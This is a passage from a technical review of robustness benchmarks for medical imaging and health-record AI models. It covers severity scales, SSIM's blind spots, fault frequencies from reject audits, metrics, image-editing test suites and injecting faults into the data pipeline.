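$$r_{\text{observed}}=r\sqrt{q_1q_2}$$

where $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the shares of the variation between models that are real rather than due to chance. If half of the variation in each measure is chance, a true correlation of 0.8 appears as 0.4. The organisers of CheXphoto could reduce this noise by using the 668 private test X-rays. These have real photographs but no computed versions, and the program that makes the computed versions is public.

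Hospitals already produce suitable pairs for acquisition faults. When a radiographer rejects a film and repeats it, the result is a faulty film and a good one of the same patient, taken a short time apart. If the department keeps both, a tester can apply the sweep to the good film and compare the model's loss on the corrupted copy with its loss on the faulty film. A radiologist would first have to confirm that the finding is still visible on the faulty film. Rejected films are also worse than most of the poor films that radiographers accept, so the test would cover the severe end of the range. Scanning the same specimen on both scanners provides the pairs for a change of scanner.

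### An experiment for health records

The health record studies described earlier each cover only one side of the comparison. Muyama et al. and Li et al. removed data artificially, while Nestor et al. and Ötles et al. measured the effects of real changes and failures.

A real laboratory outage can provide paired data, as a repeated X-ray does. Suppose the connection between the laboratory and the record system fails for six hours and the laboratory files the delayed results afterwards. If the record stores when each result became available, a tester can build two versions of each patient's history at any moment during the outage: one with only the results that were readable then, and one that also includes the results that would normally have arrived by then. The difference in the model's performance between the two versions is the real loss from the outage. The tester can then delete the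 same share of results at random from the complete version and check whether the loss is similar. For a more realistic simulation, the tester can delete all results from a six-hour window on ordinary days and compare that loss with the real one.

One outage would involve few deaths, so the tester would have to combine outages from several hospitals or measure changes in the risk scores as well as AUROC. Doctors may also act differently during an outage, for example by phoning the laboratory or postponing tests. The paired histories would not include results from tests nobody ordered.

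A change of record system offers a larger sample. A researcher with permission to see the years in MIMIC could take records from just before the 2008 change and delete values at random at increasing rates. The researcher could check whether any rate reproduces both the performance losses that Nestor and colleagues measured and the order in which their four models failed, then rename the codes in the same records, as the hospital did, and see which test better predicts those failures.

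## Setting severity and frequency, and scoring the result

A benchmark built from realistic faults can still rank models wrongly if the faults are too strong or if a rare fault counts as much as a common one. Its designer therefore has to decide how strong to make each fault, how much weight to give it, and which performance measure to report.

### Four ways to set severity

Most sweeps number their severity levels from 1 to 5, but the numbers mean different things depending on how the designer chose them.

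| Method | What a level means | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary parameters | A setting that the designer picked for each corruption | Nobody knows how it compares with real damage |
| Equal SSIM | The altered images resemble their originals to the same degree | Small but important details hardly affect SSIM |
| Physical units | A measurable amount, such as a quarter of the normal dose or five hours of delay | The units differ between faults |
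| Clinicians' judgement | Readers can still diagnose a given share of the cases | Reading takes time, and readers disagree |

Benchmark designers usually choose severity parameters arbitrarily. *Trustworthy Medical Segmentation* (Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal, 2026) tested how well networks outlined tumours in artificial brain MRI scans under eight corruptions at five severity levels. It describes severity 3 as moderate clinical degradation and severity 5 as damage that clinics rarely see, but leaves validation on real scans to future work. At severity 3, a contrast shift cut one network's overlap with the true tumour by 75.6%, while JPEG compression did much less harm. The same network's overlap also fell suddenly as noise increased, from 0.990 on clean scans to 0.986 with Gaussian noise at severity 2 and 0.089 under severe noise. When performance drops that steeply, the average over five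 levels depends mostly on how many levels the designer set beyond the drop.

When a benchmark sets severity in physical units, a hospital can check the settings against its own data. A designer who simulates a 75% dose cut or a five-hour delay in a blood result can look up how often each happens. But physical units don't put different faults on a common scale, so the designer can't tell from them whether the dose cut is worse than the delay. The same dose also produces a grainier image of a large patient than of a small one.

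Clinicians' diagnoses can put the severity of different faults on a common scale. The designer mixes altered and unaltered cases, asks several clinicians to diagnose them, and finds the level of each fault at which they still detect, say, 95% of what they detected on the originals. This also checks whether the original labels still hold for the altered cases.

The readers have to make a diagnosis, not just rate the image. *Image Quality in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Delfino, Granstedt and colleagues, 2026) describes a CT study in which three readers gave low-dose scans reconstructed with AI a mean quality score of 3.6 out of 5, against 3.4 for standard scans. But they found only 136 of 161 liver metastases on the low-dose scans, compared with 159 on the standard ones. The quality scores didn't reflect this drop in detection. The study changed the dose and the reconstruction method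 together, so it can't show which one hid the metastases.

A sensible compromise is to set severity levels in physical units and have clinicians mark the point where a diagnosis is no longer possible. Cases beyond that point belong in a separate test, in which the correct response is to reject the image.

### Why equal SSIM is not equal clinical harm

SSIM compares two images in small windows and averages the results. For a window $a$ in the original and the same window $b$ in the altered image, the usual formula is

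$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b)=\frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b+C_1)(2\sigma_{ab}+C_2)}{(\mu_a^2+\mu_b^2+C_1)(\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2+C_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance of the two windows. The small constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ keep the formula stable when the other terms are close to zero.

Averaging SSIM across an image can hide the loss of a small finding. The only visible sign of a pneumothorax is often a thin, displaced line at the edge of the lung, as Dumbrique, Hernandez and colleagues (2024) note in *Pneumothorax detection and segmentation from chest X-ray radiographs*. If the line is 60 pixels long and one pixel wide on a 224 × 224 image, and SSIM uses 11 × 11 windows, about 770 windows touch the line, fewer than 2% of the total. If a slight blur erases the line and halves SSIM in all of those windows, the average falls by less than 0.01. The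 blur also affects the rest of the image, but smooth areas of lung have little fine detail to lose. A benchmark would therefore class this blur as mild, although it has removed the evidence for the diagnosis. *Fundus Image Quality Assessment and Enhancement* (2025) also warns that SSIM may miss local changes in retinal photographs that could be crucial medical details.

Lin, Yoon and colleagues (2026) show in *Effects of Image Degradation on Deep Neural Network Classification* how much the type of damage matters at the same SSIM. They tested a network that detects fractures of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone. They altered 640 X-rays in dozens of ways and measured SSIM for most of them. Five of the results are below.

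| Alteration | Average SSIM | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 92.0% |
| JPEG compression, strength 70 | 0.913 | 86.1% |
| Gaussian blur, radius setting 2 | 0.918 | 76.3% |
| Gaussian blur, radius setting 3 | 0.867 | 72.0% |
| Whole X-ray shrunk to 600 pixels wide | 0.711 | 81.7% |

Blur and compression produced almost the same SSIM, but blur lowered the network's accuracy by 15.8 points and compression lowered it by 5.9. Shrinking the X-ray lowered SSIM much more than either blur did, but it reduced accuracy less.

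In SSIM's favour, Lin and colleagues also pooled most of the altered images, sorted them into 25 groups by SSIM, and found a strong linear relationship in which accuracy rose with SSIM. Each group mixed several kinds of damage, so this result supports using SSIM as a rough guide to damage in general, but not to make blur and compression equally severe.

SSIM also usually disagrees with human readers, according to *Benchmarking Deep Learning-Based Low-Dose CT Image Denoising Algorithms* (2024). For MRI, *Agreement of Image Quality Metrics with Radiological Evaluation* (2024) cites two studies in which other metrics that compare an image with its original agreed with radiologists better than SSIM did. Replacing SSIM with a simpler measure of pixel error doesn't solve the problem. Delfino and colleagues show two reconstructions of a brain scan with a simulated lesion. The lesion was still visible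 in the conventional reconstruction, from a fourfold accelerated scan, but missing from the AI reconstruction, from an eightfold accelerated scan. The AI reconstruction nevertheless had the lower pixel error.

SSIM can also exaggerate harmless changes. Shifting an image sideways by a few pixels lowers SSIM because the windows no longer line up, even though no information is lost. Lin and colleagues left shifted images out of their SSIM comparison for this reason. A benchmark that sets severity by SSIM, as MedFM-Robust does with its five bands, therefore cannot reliably grade poor positioning.

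### Where fault frequencies come from

Rejected-image audits are the easiest source of frequencies for X-rays. On several manufacturers' systems the collection of reject data is now almost automatic, and staff can export the data as a spreadsheet, as Neep (2023) points out in *Making the most of X‐ray reject analysis in the digital age*. *Digital radiography reject analysis* used software of this kind to study 76,325 images from two New Zealand departments. Its table of reasons attributes 79.4% of rejections in one department and 77.3% in the other to positioning. (The text of the audit also gives 92.7% and 86.3% for positioning, but those figures match the total for all staff errors, including wrong exposure, so the lower ones are probably right.)

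For chest X-rays, the shares of all images that staff rejected were as follows.

| Reason | Emergency and inpatient department | Outpatient department |
|---|---|---|
| Positioning | 4.7% | 2.1% |
| Other staff errors | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| Patient moved or took a poor breath | 0.7% | 1.4% |

These departments are in the same metropolitan area and use the same manufacturer's equipment, but positioning failures were more than twice as common in one, and movement and breathing problems were twice as common in the other. Differences between countries and types of X-ray are larger. Dasegowda and colleagues describe one audit in which staff rejected 3% of portable chest X-rays and 30% of those taken with patients lying on their side, and a Nigerian audit in which staff rejected 37% of chest films. A single set of frequencies won't suit every hospital, so a benchmark should let each hospital enter its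 own.

Audits also depend on what the software lets staff record. The outpatient department in New Zealand reported no collimation errors (a beam of the wrong size or in the wrong place) because its software didn't list them as a reason. The other department reported 171.

A bigger limitation is that audits don't count faults in accepted images. The first department rejected about 4 in 1,000 images for wrong exposure, but many more may have been somewhat underexposed and still acceptable. A radiographer can estimate how many by grading a random sample of accepted images. Equipment logs and file headers can also help, because they may record the exposure settings for every image.

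Hospital computer systems keep similar logs of failed data feeds. For example, the live infection model that Ötles and colleagues studied failed to run on about 3% of days. Stored availability times show how often results arrive late. Neither source shows whether a recorded value is correct, so someone has to check it against the patient's chart.

### Targeted chart validation

Reading charts is slow, so researchers have to choose which ones to read. Lotspeich, Tahir and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Data Challenges to Measure Whole-Person Health in Electronic Health Records*, had funds to check 100 of 1,000 patients. They wanted to know whether an index of poor health, based on ten measurements such as blood pressure and cholesterol, was associated with hospital and emergency visits. They checked the charts in three waves:

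1. Four patients for a pilot. Four auditors each read all four charts, and their findings agreed closely.
2. 48 patients in equal numbers from four groups, which combined a high or low index with a hospital visit or none.
3. 48 patients whose outcomes a first model had predicted worst.

For the last wave, they calculated each patient's residual, the difference between what happened and what the model predicted:

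$$r_i=Y_i-\hat{P}(Y_i=1)$$

$Y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ had a visit and 0 otherwise. A patient who had a visit despite a predicted probability of 10% has a residual of 0.9. The researchers chose the 24 patients with the highest residuals and the 24 with the lowest, because simulations had shown that choosing them would give the most precise estimate of the association.

When a measurement was missing, the auditors looked for clues on a list that clinicians had drawn up. For example, if a patient had no HbA1c result (a measure of long-term blood sugar), they looked for a diagnosis of diabetes. This filled 21% of the gaps. But the clues could only show that a value was probably unhealthy, so the recovered data are biased towards illness.

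The values that were present were very accurate. The extracted data identified 99.5% of the truly unhealthy components and wrongly marked about 2% of the healthy ones as unhealthy. But in the first 52 charts, the auditors couldn't find 31% of the vital signs that the research data contained. The extraction program expected vital signs at every visit, and when staff had taken none, such as at a physiotherapy appointment, it filled in values from other visits. A designer working from a standard list of corruptions would be unlikely to think of that fault.

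Choosing patients by their residuals would not work for estimating how often faults occur. These patients may have more errors than others, and patients with small residuals have no chance of selection, so no weighting can correct the estimate. A designer should instead choose at random within groups and weight each group by its size. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 records look suspicious and 900 look normal, and that auditors read 50 of each. They find faults in 20 of the suspicious records and 1 of the normal ones. The estimated number of faulty records is

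$$100\times\frac{20}{50}+900\times\frac{1}{50}=40+18=58$$

The estimated frequency is therefore 5.8%. The unweighted share of faulty charts, 21 out of 100, would greatly overestimate it. Sampling will often miss rare faults entirely. If a fault affects one record in 1,000, a random sample of 100 charts has about a 90% chance of containing none.

### How frequencies can reverse a ranking

An invented example shows how much the frequency of each fault can matter. Three faults occur in a hospital's X-rays, and no image has more than one of them. The table gives the rise in each model's error rate, in percentage points, and the expected number of extra errors per 10,000 images.

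| Fault | Images affected per 10,000 | Rise in error rate, model A | Rise in error rate, model B | Extra errors, model A | Extra errors, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe noise | 10 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 0.2 |
| Underexposure | 800 | 1 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
| Rotation | 1,000 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 40 |
| Equal-weight mean | | 7.3 | 3.3 | | |
| Total | | | | 20 | 72.2 |

Model B would score better on a benchmark that weights the faults equally, because its error rate rises by 3.3 points on average, against 7.3 for model A. In the hospital, however, model B would make about 72 extra errors and model A about 20. MedMNIST-C's normalised error also gives every corruption equal weight, so it could produce the same reversal.

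Even a rough audit of the frequencies would be enough to choose between the two models, because severe noise would have to affect 300 images instead of 10 before they made the same number of extra errors.

A benchmark should still report results on severe noise separately. The total treats all errors as equally harmful, but the patients who are hardest to image are often the sickest. If a mistake on a severely noisy image did 30 times as much harm as any other mistake, the two models would be equally harmful overall. Rare faults can also cluster. The ten noisy images might all come from a single failing detector on one afternoon, and model A would then be much less reliable for every patient scanned on that machine. A hospital that knows about the weakness can stop the model from reading such images, but it can't learn of the weakness from the total alone.

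### Mean, worst-case and probabilistic robustness

The example used two different averages. Let $L_k$ be the rise in a model's error rate under fault $k$, $p_k$ the share of images with that fault, and $K$ the number of faults. The usual summaries are

$$\text{mean loss}=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}L_k\qquad \text{expected loss}=\sum_{k=1}^{K}p_kL_k\qquad \text{worst-case loss}=\max_k L_k$$

The worst-case loss is 20 points for model A and 4 for model B. Calculating it doesn't require knowing how often each fault occurs, but the result depends entirely on which faults the designer includes and how strong they are. A single unrealistically strong corruption would set the worst case for every model.

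These summaries describe a whole test set. Probabilistic robustness starts from a single image and asks how likely the model is to stay correct when a random perturbation alters it. Zhang, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Probabilistic Robustness in Medical Image Classification*, define it in a way that can be written as

$$R(x,\gamma)=\mathbb{P}_{\delta\sim \Pr(\cdot\mid x),\ \|\delta\|\le\gamma}\big[f(x+\delta)=y\big]$$

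Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\delta$ the random change and $\gamma$ the limit on its size. If a model is right on 990 of 1,000 randomly altered versions of an image, its estimated probabilistic robustness on that image is 0.99. It would fail a strict worst-case measure, because at least one alteration leads to a wrong answer.

Accuracy on each image shows differences that are lost in an average. A model with an average accuracy of 90% might be right 90% of the time on every patient's image, or right every time for nine patients in ten and wrong every time for the tenth. A repeat X-ray would often correct the first model's mistake but not the second's. A benchmark can distinguish the two by reporting how many images have an accuracy below some threshold, such as 95%.

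In a small experiment on images of colorectal tissue, ResNet-18 classified 90.7% of clean images correctly. Its probabilistic robustness was 77.0% under changes in colour saturation, 66.0% under defocus and 40.2% under motion blur. ResNet-50 was more accurate on clean images, but its robustness under motion blur was only 40.7%. These robustness figures depend on the distribution $\Pr(\cdot\mid x)$, which the tester chooses. They estimate performance in a hospital only if that distribution is based on the image faults that occur in that hospital.

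### Losses that AUROC hides

The error rates above assume a fixed decision threshold, whereas AUROC uses none. In *Robustness Stress Testing in Medical Image Classification*, Islam, Li and Glocker (2023) found that the two measures can lead to very different conclusions. They trained networks on chest X-rays from CheXpert and tested them on X-rays from CheXpert and another collection, MIMIC-CXR. Their progressive stress tests changed the images' gamma, contrast, brightness, sharpness and blur in small steps, with up to six severity levels.

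In most cases AUROC hardly changed. But at a fixed threshold, the true positive rate and the false positive rate often rose or fell together, because the alterations shifted the models' probabilities up or down while largely preserving the ranking of patients. A hospital that sets its threshold once would have more false alarms or miss more disease, and AUROC alone would not show this.

Vision transformers had steadier rates than convolutional networks. However, the transformer ViT was much less robust without pretraining on everyday photographs, so its pretraining may matter more than its design. The study made all its changes computationally to finished images, so it is better evidence about the choice of metric than about real equipment.

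The scaphoid study shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough either. One of its alterations was CLAHE, a local contrast filter that some viewing software applies to help human readers. The counts below are calculated from the published rates for 295 fractured and 345 normal wrists.

| Images | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Missed fractures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 92.0% | 91.5% | 91.2% | 26 | 25 |
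| Gaussian blur, radius setting 2 | 76.3% | 68.2% | 90.8% | 27 | 125 |
| CLAHE, strongest setting | 77.0% | 93.5% | 53.9% | 136 | 11 |

Blur and CLAHE lowered accuracy by nearly the same amount but caused opposite errors. With blur, the network still detected most fractures but raised five times as many false alarms, so recall held while precision fell. In practice, more patients would be sent for unnecessary scans. With CLAHE, the network missed nearly half of the fractures, so patients would be sent home with undiagnosed broken wrists.

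Nearly half of the test patients had a fracture. The false alarms would matter more in ordinary use, where fewer patients would have one. If only 10% of patients had a fracture and the network's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, precision would be about 58% on clean images and 22% on blurred ones.

Calibration needs a separate measure. A common one, the expected calibration error, puts predictions with similar probabilities into groups and averages the gap between prediction and outcome:

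$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\bar{y}_b-\bar{p}_b\big|$$

Group $b$ contains $n_b$ of the $N$ patients, $\bar{p}_b$ is their average predicted probability and $\bar{y}_b$ is the share who have the disease. If a model gives 100 patients with underexposed films a pneumonia probability of about 30%, and 50 of them have pneumonia, the gap for that group is 20 points. A model should also become less certain as the image gets worse. In the experiment on artificial brain scans, Kaliaperumal and Kaliaperumal used the network's uncertainty to flag failed tumour outlines, with an AUROC of 0.843. If the result also holds for real scans, software could send the flagged cases to a radiologist.

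Averages over all patients can hide harm to some groups. The stress tests by Islam and colleagues revealed differences for under-represented groups such as Black patients, who made up 7% of the CheXpert data. Adding altered images to the training data improved robustness, particularly for one convolutional network, but disadvantaged female patients with some model designs.

The frequency of a fault can also differ between groups. Suppose rotation affects 10% of all films but 40% of those from intensive care. Model B in the earlier example, which loses 4 points under rotation, would make 4 extra errors per 1,000 films overall and 16 per 1,000 in intensive care. It may also perform worse on clean films there, since Wang and colleagues found that chest X-ray models do worse for patients who probably had the disease before the X-ray. A benchmark should therefore calculate each group's expected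 loss from that group's own fault frequencies, and include groups based on clinical context as well as age, sex and race.

### Models that ignore their input

All the measures of loss above are flawed because a model that gives every patient the same answer gets a perfect score. Its answer can't change when the image gets worse, so its mean, expected and worst-case losses are all zero. Several of the vision-language models in the MediMeta-C results probably looked robust for this reason.

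Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, designed an audit to detect such models. They asked eight systems yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays, such as whether a named finding was present. They kept each question the same and changed the image in several ways:

- Replace the X-ray with one from another patient who has the same correct answer. The system's answer should stay the same.
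- Replace it with one from a patient who has the opposite answer. The system's answer should change.
- Black out the area in which a radiologist had marked the finding.
- Black out an area of the same size elsewhere, usually the mirror image of the marked area on the other side of the chest.

The table shows the percentage of originally correct answers that stayed the same or changed, for the six systems that received images. RAD-DINO, a simple classifier built on image features, is included for comparison.

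| System | Same after same-label swap | Changed after opposite-label swap | Changed with finding hidden | Same with other area hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 86.4 | 15.0 | 40.0 | 52.0 |
| RAD-DINO | 82.3 | 59.5 | 6.3 | 97.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 77.7 | 53.6 | 29.8 | 90.4 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 76.1 | 53.5 | 33.5 | 84.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 74.3 | 48.4 | 17.5 | 86.5 |

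LLaVA-Med-7B, a medical model, has perfect scores in both stability columns because it answered "yes" to every question. A benchmark that tested only stability would rank it first, even though its answers did not depend on the X-ray.

Ordinary accuracy didn't reliably expose the problem. MedGemma-27B-text, a language model that received no images, scored 55.3% on the full set of questions and beat two of the systems that received images. On a subset in which every finding was present, it scored 91.8%, higher than Gemma-4-26B, because it usually answered "yes". On questions that required the image, Gemma-4-26B led it by 10.4 points of balanced accuracy.

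The swaps are stronger evidence than the blacked-out areas. RAD-DINO had the highest balanced accuracy on questions that required the image and responded best to the swaps, but hiding the finding changed only 6.3% of its correct answers. It may have used signs outside the marked area. Some X-rays had two or more marked areas, and the researchers hid only one at a time. The 40.0% and 52.0% for Mistral-Small-4-119B come from only 25 answers. Hiding a finding may also not preserve the label, in which case the most sensible answer is that the image is unusable.

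Gemma-4-26B declined to answer 1,599 of 1,852 questions when a photograph of a cat replaced the X-ray, usually on the ground that the image showed no chest. It declined only 840 when random noise replaced the X-ray. A system that can recognise an irrelevant photograph may therefore still give a diagnosis from an unreadable image.

### Pairing stability with change

Each stability test needs a paired test with a different correct answer. The paired test should contain the same fault wherever possible, so that the model can't pass both by treating damaged inputs differently.

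| Answer should stay the same | Answer should change |
|---|---|
| Underexpose a film that shows pneumonia | Underexpose a film from a similar patient without pneumonia by the same amount |
| Hide a corner of a film that shows a pneumothorax | Hide the pneumothorax, after which the model should call the film unreadable or stop reporting the finding |
| Rename the code for glucose | Rename the code and replace a normal glucose with a dangerously low one |
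| Delay a potassium result that repeats the previous value | Let a dangerously high potassium result arrive after the same delay |

A risk model's answer is a probability, so the designer has to specify how far the probability may move in the first column and in which direction it should move in the second. The rest of the record must also fit the new value, or the model may reasonably treat that value as an error.

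Averaging the two columns would still give an unresponsive model half marks. The measure that Lotfinia and colleagues use for the swaps avoids this:

$$\text{score}=\%\,\text{same when it should be}+\%\,\text{changed when it should}-100$$

A model that never changes its answer scores $100+0-100=0$. One that answers at random, with equal chances of "yes" and "no", scores $50+50-100=0$. A perfect model scores 100. In the audit, RAD-DINO scored 41.8 and Gemma-4-26B scored 30.9. Mistral-Small-4-119B scored 1.4, not clearly different from zero, because it changed its answers almost as often when the correct answer stayed the same as when the correct answer changed.

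## Proposals for clinically grounded test suites

Test designers have to decide which faults to include and how to produce them before they can weight or score them. Researchers have proposed basing tests on the model's stated intended use, editing X-rays with a generative model, injecting faults into the software that feeds a health record model, and rewording clinical questions in fixed steps. Each method covers a different part of the problem, so a hospital would probably need several.

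### Tests written from a specification

In *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications*, Xian, Baker and colleagues (2025) looked at more than 50 biomedical foundation models and found no robustness test for about 31%. The most common evidence, offered for 33%, was consistent performance on several datasets. Only about 10% had a test on data from an outside site. Consistent performance is weak evidence because the differences between the datasets are usually unknown. If all of them contain well-exposed films of standing patients, a model can do well on every one and still fail on films taken at the bedside.

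Xian and colleagues propose that developers write a robustness specification for each task, listing the situations where the model must keep working. Each entry links a possible data problem to the performance measure that must hold up, and the developer turns it into a few quantitative tests. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in the same way, into "robustness of what" and "robustness to what".

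One of Xian's examples is a program that drafts reports on MRI scans. It has to handle scanners from the four largest manufacturers, different resolutions and acquisition modes, common artefacts, typing errors in the request and conversations of up to 15 turns. It is allowed to reject a scan of very poor quality. Under the same method, a chest X-ray classifier would have different specifications in an outpatient clinic and in intensive care. Most outpatients stand and face the detector, but the intensive care specification would have to include slumped patients, shallow breaths and chest drains.

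The proposal includes no experiment, and its examples are vague. "Common imaging artifacts" doesn't specify which artifacts to test, how severe they should be or what result counts as a pass, so two developers could both claim to meet the requirement after running very different tests. A developer could also leave out the artifacts that its model handles badly. Xian and colleagues want the research community to endorse specifications, which would make such omissions easier to notice.

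Someone also has to check that each entry could happen in clinical care. Chang, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine*, reviewed 33 studies of medical language models and judged that only 11 tested them in a clinically plausible way. Even among the 19 studies that involved experts, only eight met this standard. Nineteen of the 33 studies failed outright, and 15 of those relied on deliberate attempts to deceive the model, such as hidden instructions in an image.

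Chang and colleagues' rules for borderline cases are useful to a benchmark designer. They treat "not documented" as a realistic gap in a record, but not an artificial placeholder in the middle of a sentence. False information is plausible if a patient could have misremembered it or a colleague could have passed it on by mistake. The rules do exclude some useful tests. Chang and colleagues count *The MedPerturb Dataset* as implausible because it swaps patients' genders, but such swaps are a sensible way to look for bias. Plausibility matters most when a test is meant to estimate performance in ordinary use, and Chang and colleagues want such tests to supplement adversarial ones.

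### Editing one feature of an X-ray

Some entries in a specification require images that hospitals rarely produce. To check whether a classifier recognises chest drains instead of pneumothoraces, a tester needs films with a drain and no pneumothorax. Such films are scarce because doctors insert the drain to treat the pneumothorax. One public collection has only 16 of them in its test set.

*RadEdit* (Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues, 2023) produced 628 more images by using a diffusion model to remove the pneumothorax from real films. A diffusion model is a network that creates images by removing noise in many small steps, guided by a written description. To edit a film, the program first computes a series of noisy versions from which it can recover the original. It then removes the noise again, guided by a new description of a normal chest.

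The diffusion model was trained on films with the same bias, so when it removes a pneumothorax it may remove the drain as well. RadEdit prevents this with two masks. The text description guides changes only inside the "edit" mask, which covers the pneumothorax. After each step, the program restores the area inside the "keep" mask, which covers the drain. The rest of the film may change slightly to avoid a visible seam. A separate model then compares the change in the image with the change in the text, and the program discards edits that match poorly.

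The researchers also removed signs of COVID-19 from films while keeping the side markers and other features that revealed which collection a film came from. They tested two classifiers for each disease. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Disease | Classifier's training data | Real test films | Edited films |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 | Sick and healthy patients from different collections | 99.1 | 5.5 |
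| COVID-19 | Sick and healthy patients from the same source | 74.4 | 76.0 |
| Pneumothorax | Drains almost always accompany the disease | 93.3 | 17.9 |
| Pneumothorax | Another collection, with outlines of drains and pneumothoraces | 93.7 | 81.7 |

The second classifier for each disease is a control. If editing had ruined the films, both classifiers should have failed, so the failure of only the first is good evidence that it relied on the collection or the drain. On an ordinary test set, the COVID-19 classifier that relied on the shortcut would have scored 25 points higher than its control.

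The control is less reassuring for pneumothorax, where accuracy still fell by 12 points. The second classifier may rely slightly on drains, or the edits may have left traces of the disease. All the edited films are also negative, so a classifier that never reported a pneumothorax would score 100% on them. A fair test would add edited films that still show the disease.

### When an edit changes the correct answer

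Pérez-García and colleagues acknowledge that no generative method can guarantee edits free of unwanted changes. They measured one kind of damage by adding fluid to images of healthy lungs and asking a network to outline the lungs. The network's outlines overlapped the reference outlines by 95.5% on the original films, 93.9% after edits with RadEdit, and 78.9% after edits with LANCE, which uses a description and no masks. LANCE had moved the edges of the lungs, so the reference outlines no longer fitted the films, and someone who saw only the final score would have wrongly attributed the drop to the network.

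Rafferty, Ramaesh and Rajan (2025), in *CoRPA*, change much more of the image. Their method works through the radiology report:

1. A program marks which of 17 clinical concepts, such as "nodule" or "enlarged heart", appear in a patient's report.
2. It changes some of the concepts at random.
3. It rewrites the report to match, with sentences from other patients' reports.
4. A diffusion model generates a completely new X-ray from the rewritten report.

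Some changes replace one sign of a diagnosis with another sign of the same diagnosis. These fooled the seven classifiers 47.3% of the time on average. Other changes add signs of a second disease, and the classifiers then had to rank both the original and the new diagnosis in their top two. They failed to do so 88.2% of the time. Rafferty and colleagues conclude that clinically focused tests expose weaknesses that ordinary adversarial attacks miss.

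The 88.2% figure is hard to interpret because the required answer is sometimes contradictory. When the program adds pneumonia to a healthy film, the published rule requires the classifier's top two answers to be "healthy" and "pneumonia". A classifier that ranked pneumonia first and fluid around the lung second would count as fooled. By the published counts, about 56% of the images in this group began as healthy films.

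The generated images may also be poor test material. The seven classifiers' average AUROCs were between 0.65 and 0.85 on real films but between 0.52 and 0.55 on the generated ones, which is close to guessing. Either every classifier is extremely fragile or the images don't show the diseases clearly enough. Testing the classifiers on images generated from the unaltered reports would help to separate these explanations. If they fail on those too, the altered concepts are not the cause.

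CoRPA is also meant to imitate diagnostic errors, but overlooking a nodule doesn't change the film. The method creates an image of a different patient who is supposed to have the new finding. These images could be useful for testing rare combinations of diseases if radiologists first confirm that the images show them. RadEdit is the better basis for a perturbation test because it preserves most of the original film.

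### Traces of the generator

A clinically correct edit can still mislead a classifier that reacts to traces left by the image generator. *From Augmentation to Synthetic Evidence* shows that such traces are easy to find. The researchers trained a simple classifier to separate real X-rays from those made by one generator. It flagged as synthetic 93.5% of images from a second, unseen generator, and only 4.8% of real X-rays from the collection it had trained on.

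A benchmark designer might therefore use such a detector to check whether edited films look real, but it often flags genuine films too. It flagged 59.4% of genuine films from another American collection, and 82% of genuine films after ordinary JPEG compression. A flagged film may simply come from another hospital. All the artificial images in this study were generated from scratch, so films with one small edit may carry fewer traces for the detector to find.

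Automatic quality checks have a different weakness. In the same study, the medical model MedGemma 1.5 judged whether each film was technically adequate.

| Films | Passed the quality check |
|---|---|
| Genuine, PA | 83.1% |
| Genuine, AP | 47.5% |
| Generated, first generator | 66.8% |
| Generated, second generator | 53.1% |

Both sets of generated films passed the check more often than the real bedside (AP) films. Using it to remove unrealistic images would discard more than half of the real bedside films and keep most of the generated ones. The check was also poor at detecting damage. In 1,800 pairs of a clean film and a blurred, shrunken or noisy copy, it scored the clean film higher in 650 and the damaged copy higher in 426.

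A better control is to run each film through the editor without requesting any change, then test the model on the original, the unchanged copy and the edited copy. Suppose accuracy is 93% on the originals, 90% on the unchanged copies and 80% on the edited ones. The editor then accounts for about 3 points of the loss and the clinical change for about 10.

### Faults injected into the data pipeline

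Health records need a different method because a program calculates many of a model's inputs from the same few measurements. Altering one input in the finished table can therefore produce a record that no real patient could have. Fault injection, a long-established way of testing software, avoids this by introducing an error at an early step and letting the later steps run as usual.

In an invented example, a patient's creatinine was 1.0 mg/dL yesterday morning, 1.1 at 6 p.m. yesterday and 1.9 at 6 a.m. today. The laboratory normally files the morning result by 6:30, but today's is late. The table shows the input a model receives at 7 a.m.

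| Input | No fault | Fault in the finished table | Fault in the raw data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest creatinine | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Change since yesterday morning | +0.9 | +0.9 | +0.1 |
| Highest value in 24 hours | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| Hours since the latest available sample | 1 | 1 | 13 |

In the third column, the tester replaces only the latest value. The other three inputs still show that the patient's kidneys are failing, so the model may pass the test by raising an alarm that it would not raise in the hospital. In the last column, the tester changes when the result became available and rebuilds every input to match. The doctor's order stays in the record, as it would in reality, so a well-designed system could tell staff that a result is overdue.

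The method also tests the hospital's range checks, because injected errors must pass them to reach the model. A fault can also arise after the raw data are recorded. If the program that builds the model's inputs crashes, the model uses yesterday's table even though the raw data are correct. To simulate this, the tester should freeze the table and leave the raw data unchanged.

Existing tools cover parts of this. EHR2Trace stores the availability times that a tester needs to delay results properly, while EHR-RobustGym alters only the clinician's question. A hospital could test a commercial alert whose code is secret by sending faulty messages to a test copy of its record system and checking the resulting scores. That requires the vendor's cooperation and considerable staff time.

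### Clinical questions perturbed in steps

Language models that answer clinicians' questions need perturbed wording as well as perturbed data. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, built 92 questions from an American guideline on lung cancer and defined four versions:

- **P0:** a clear, complete question.
- **P1:** vague or informal wording, such as "kidneys not great" for reduced kidney function.
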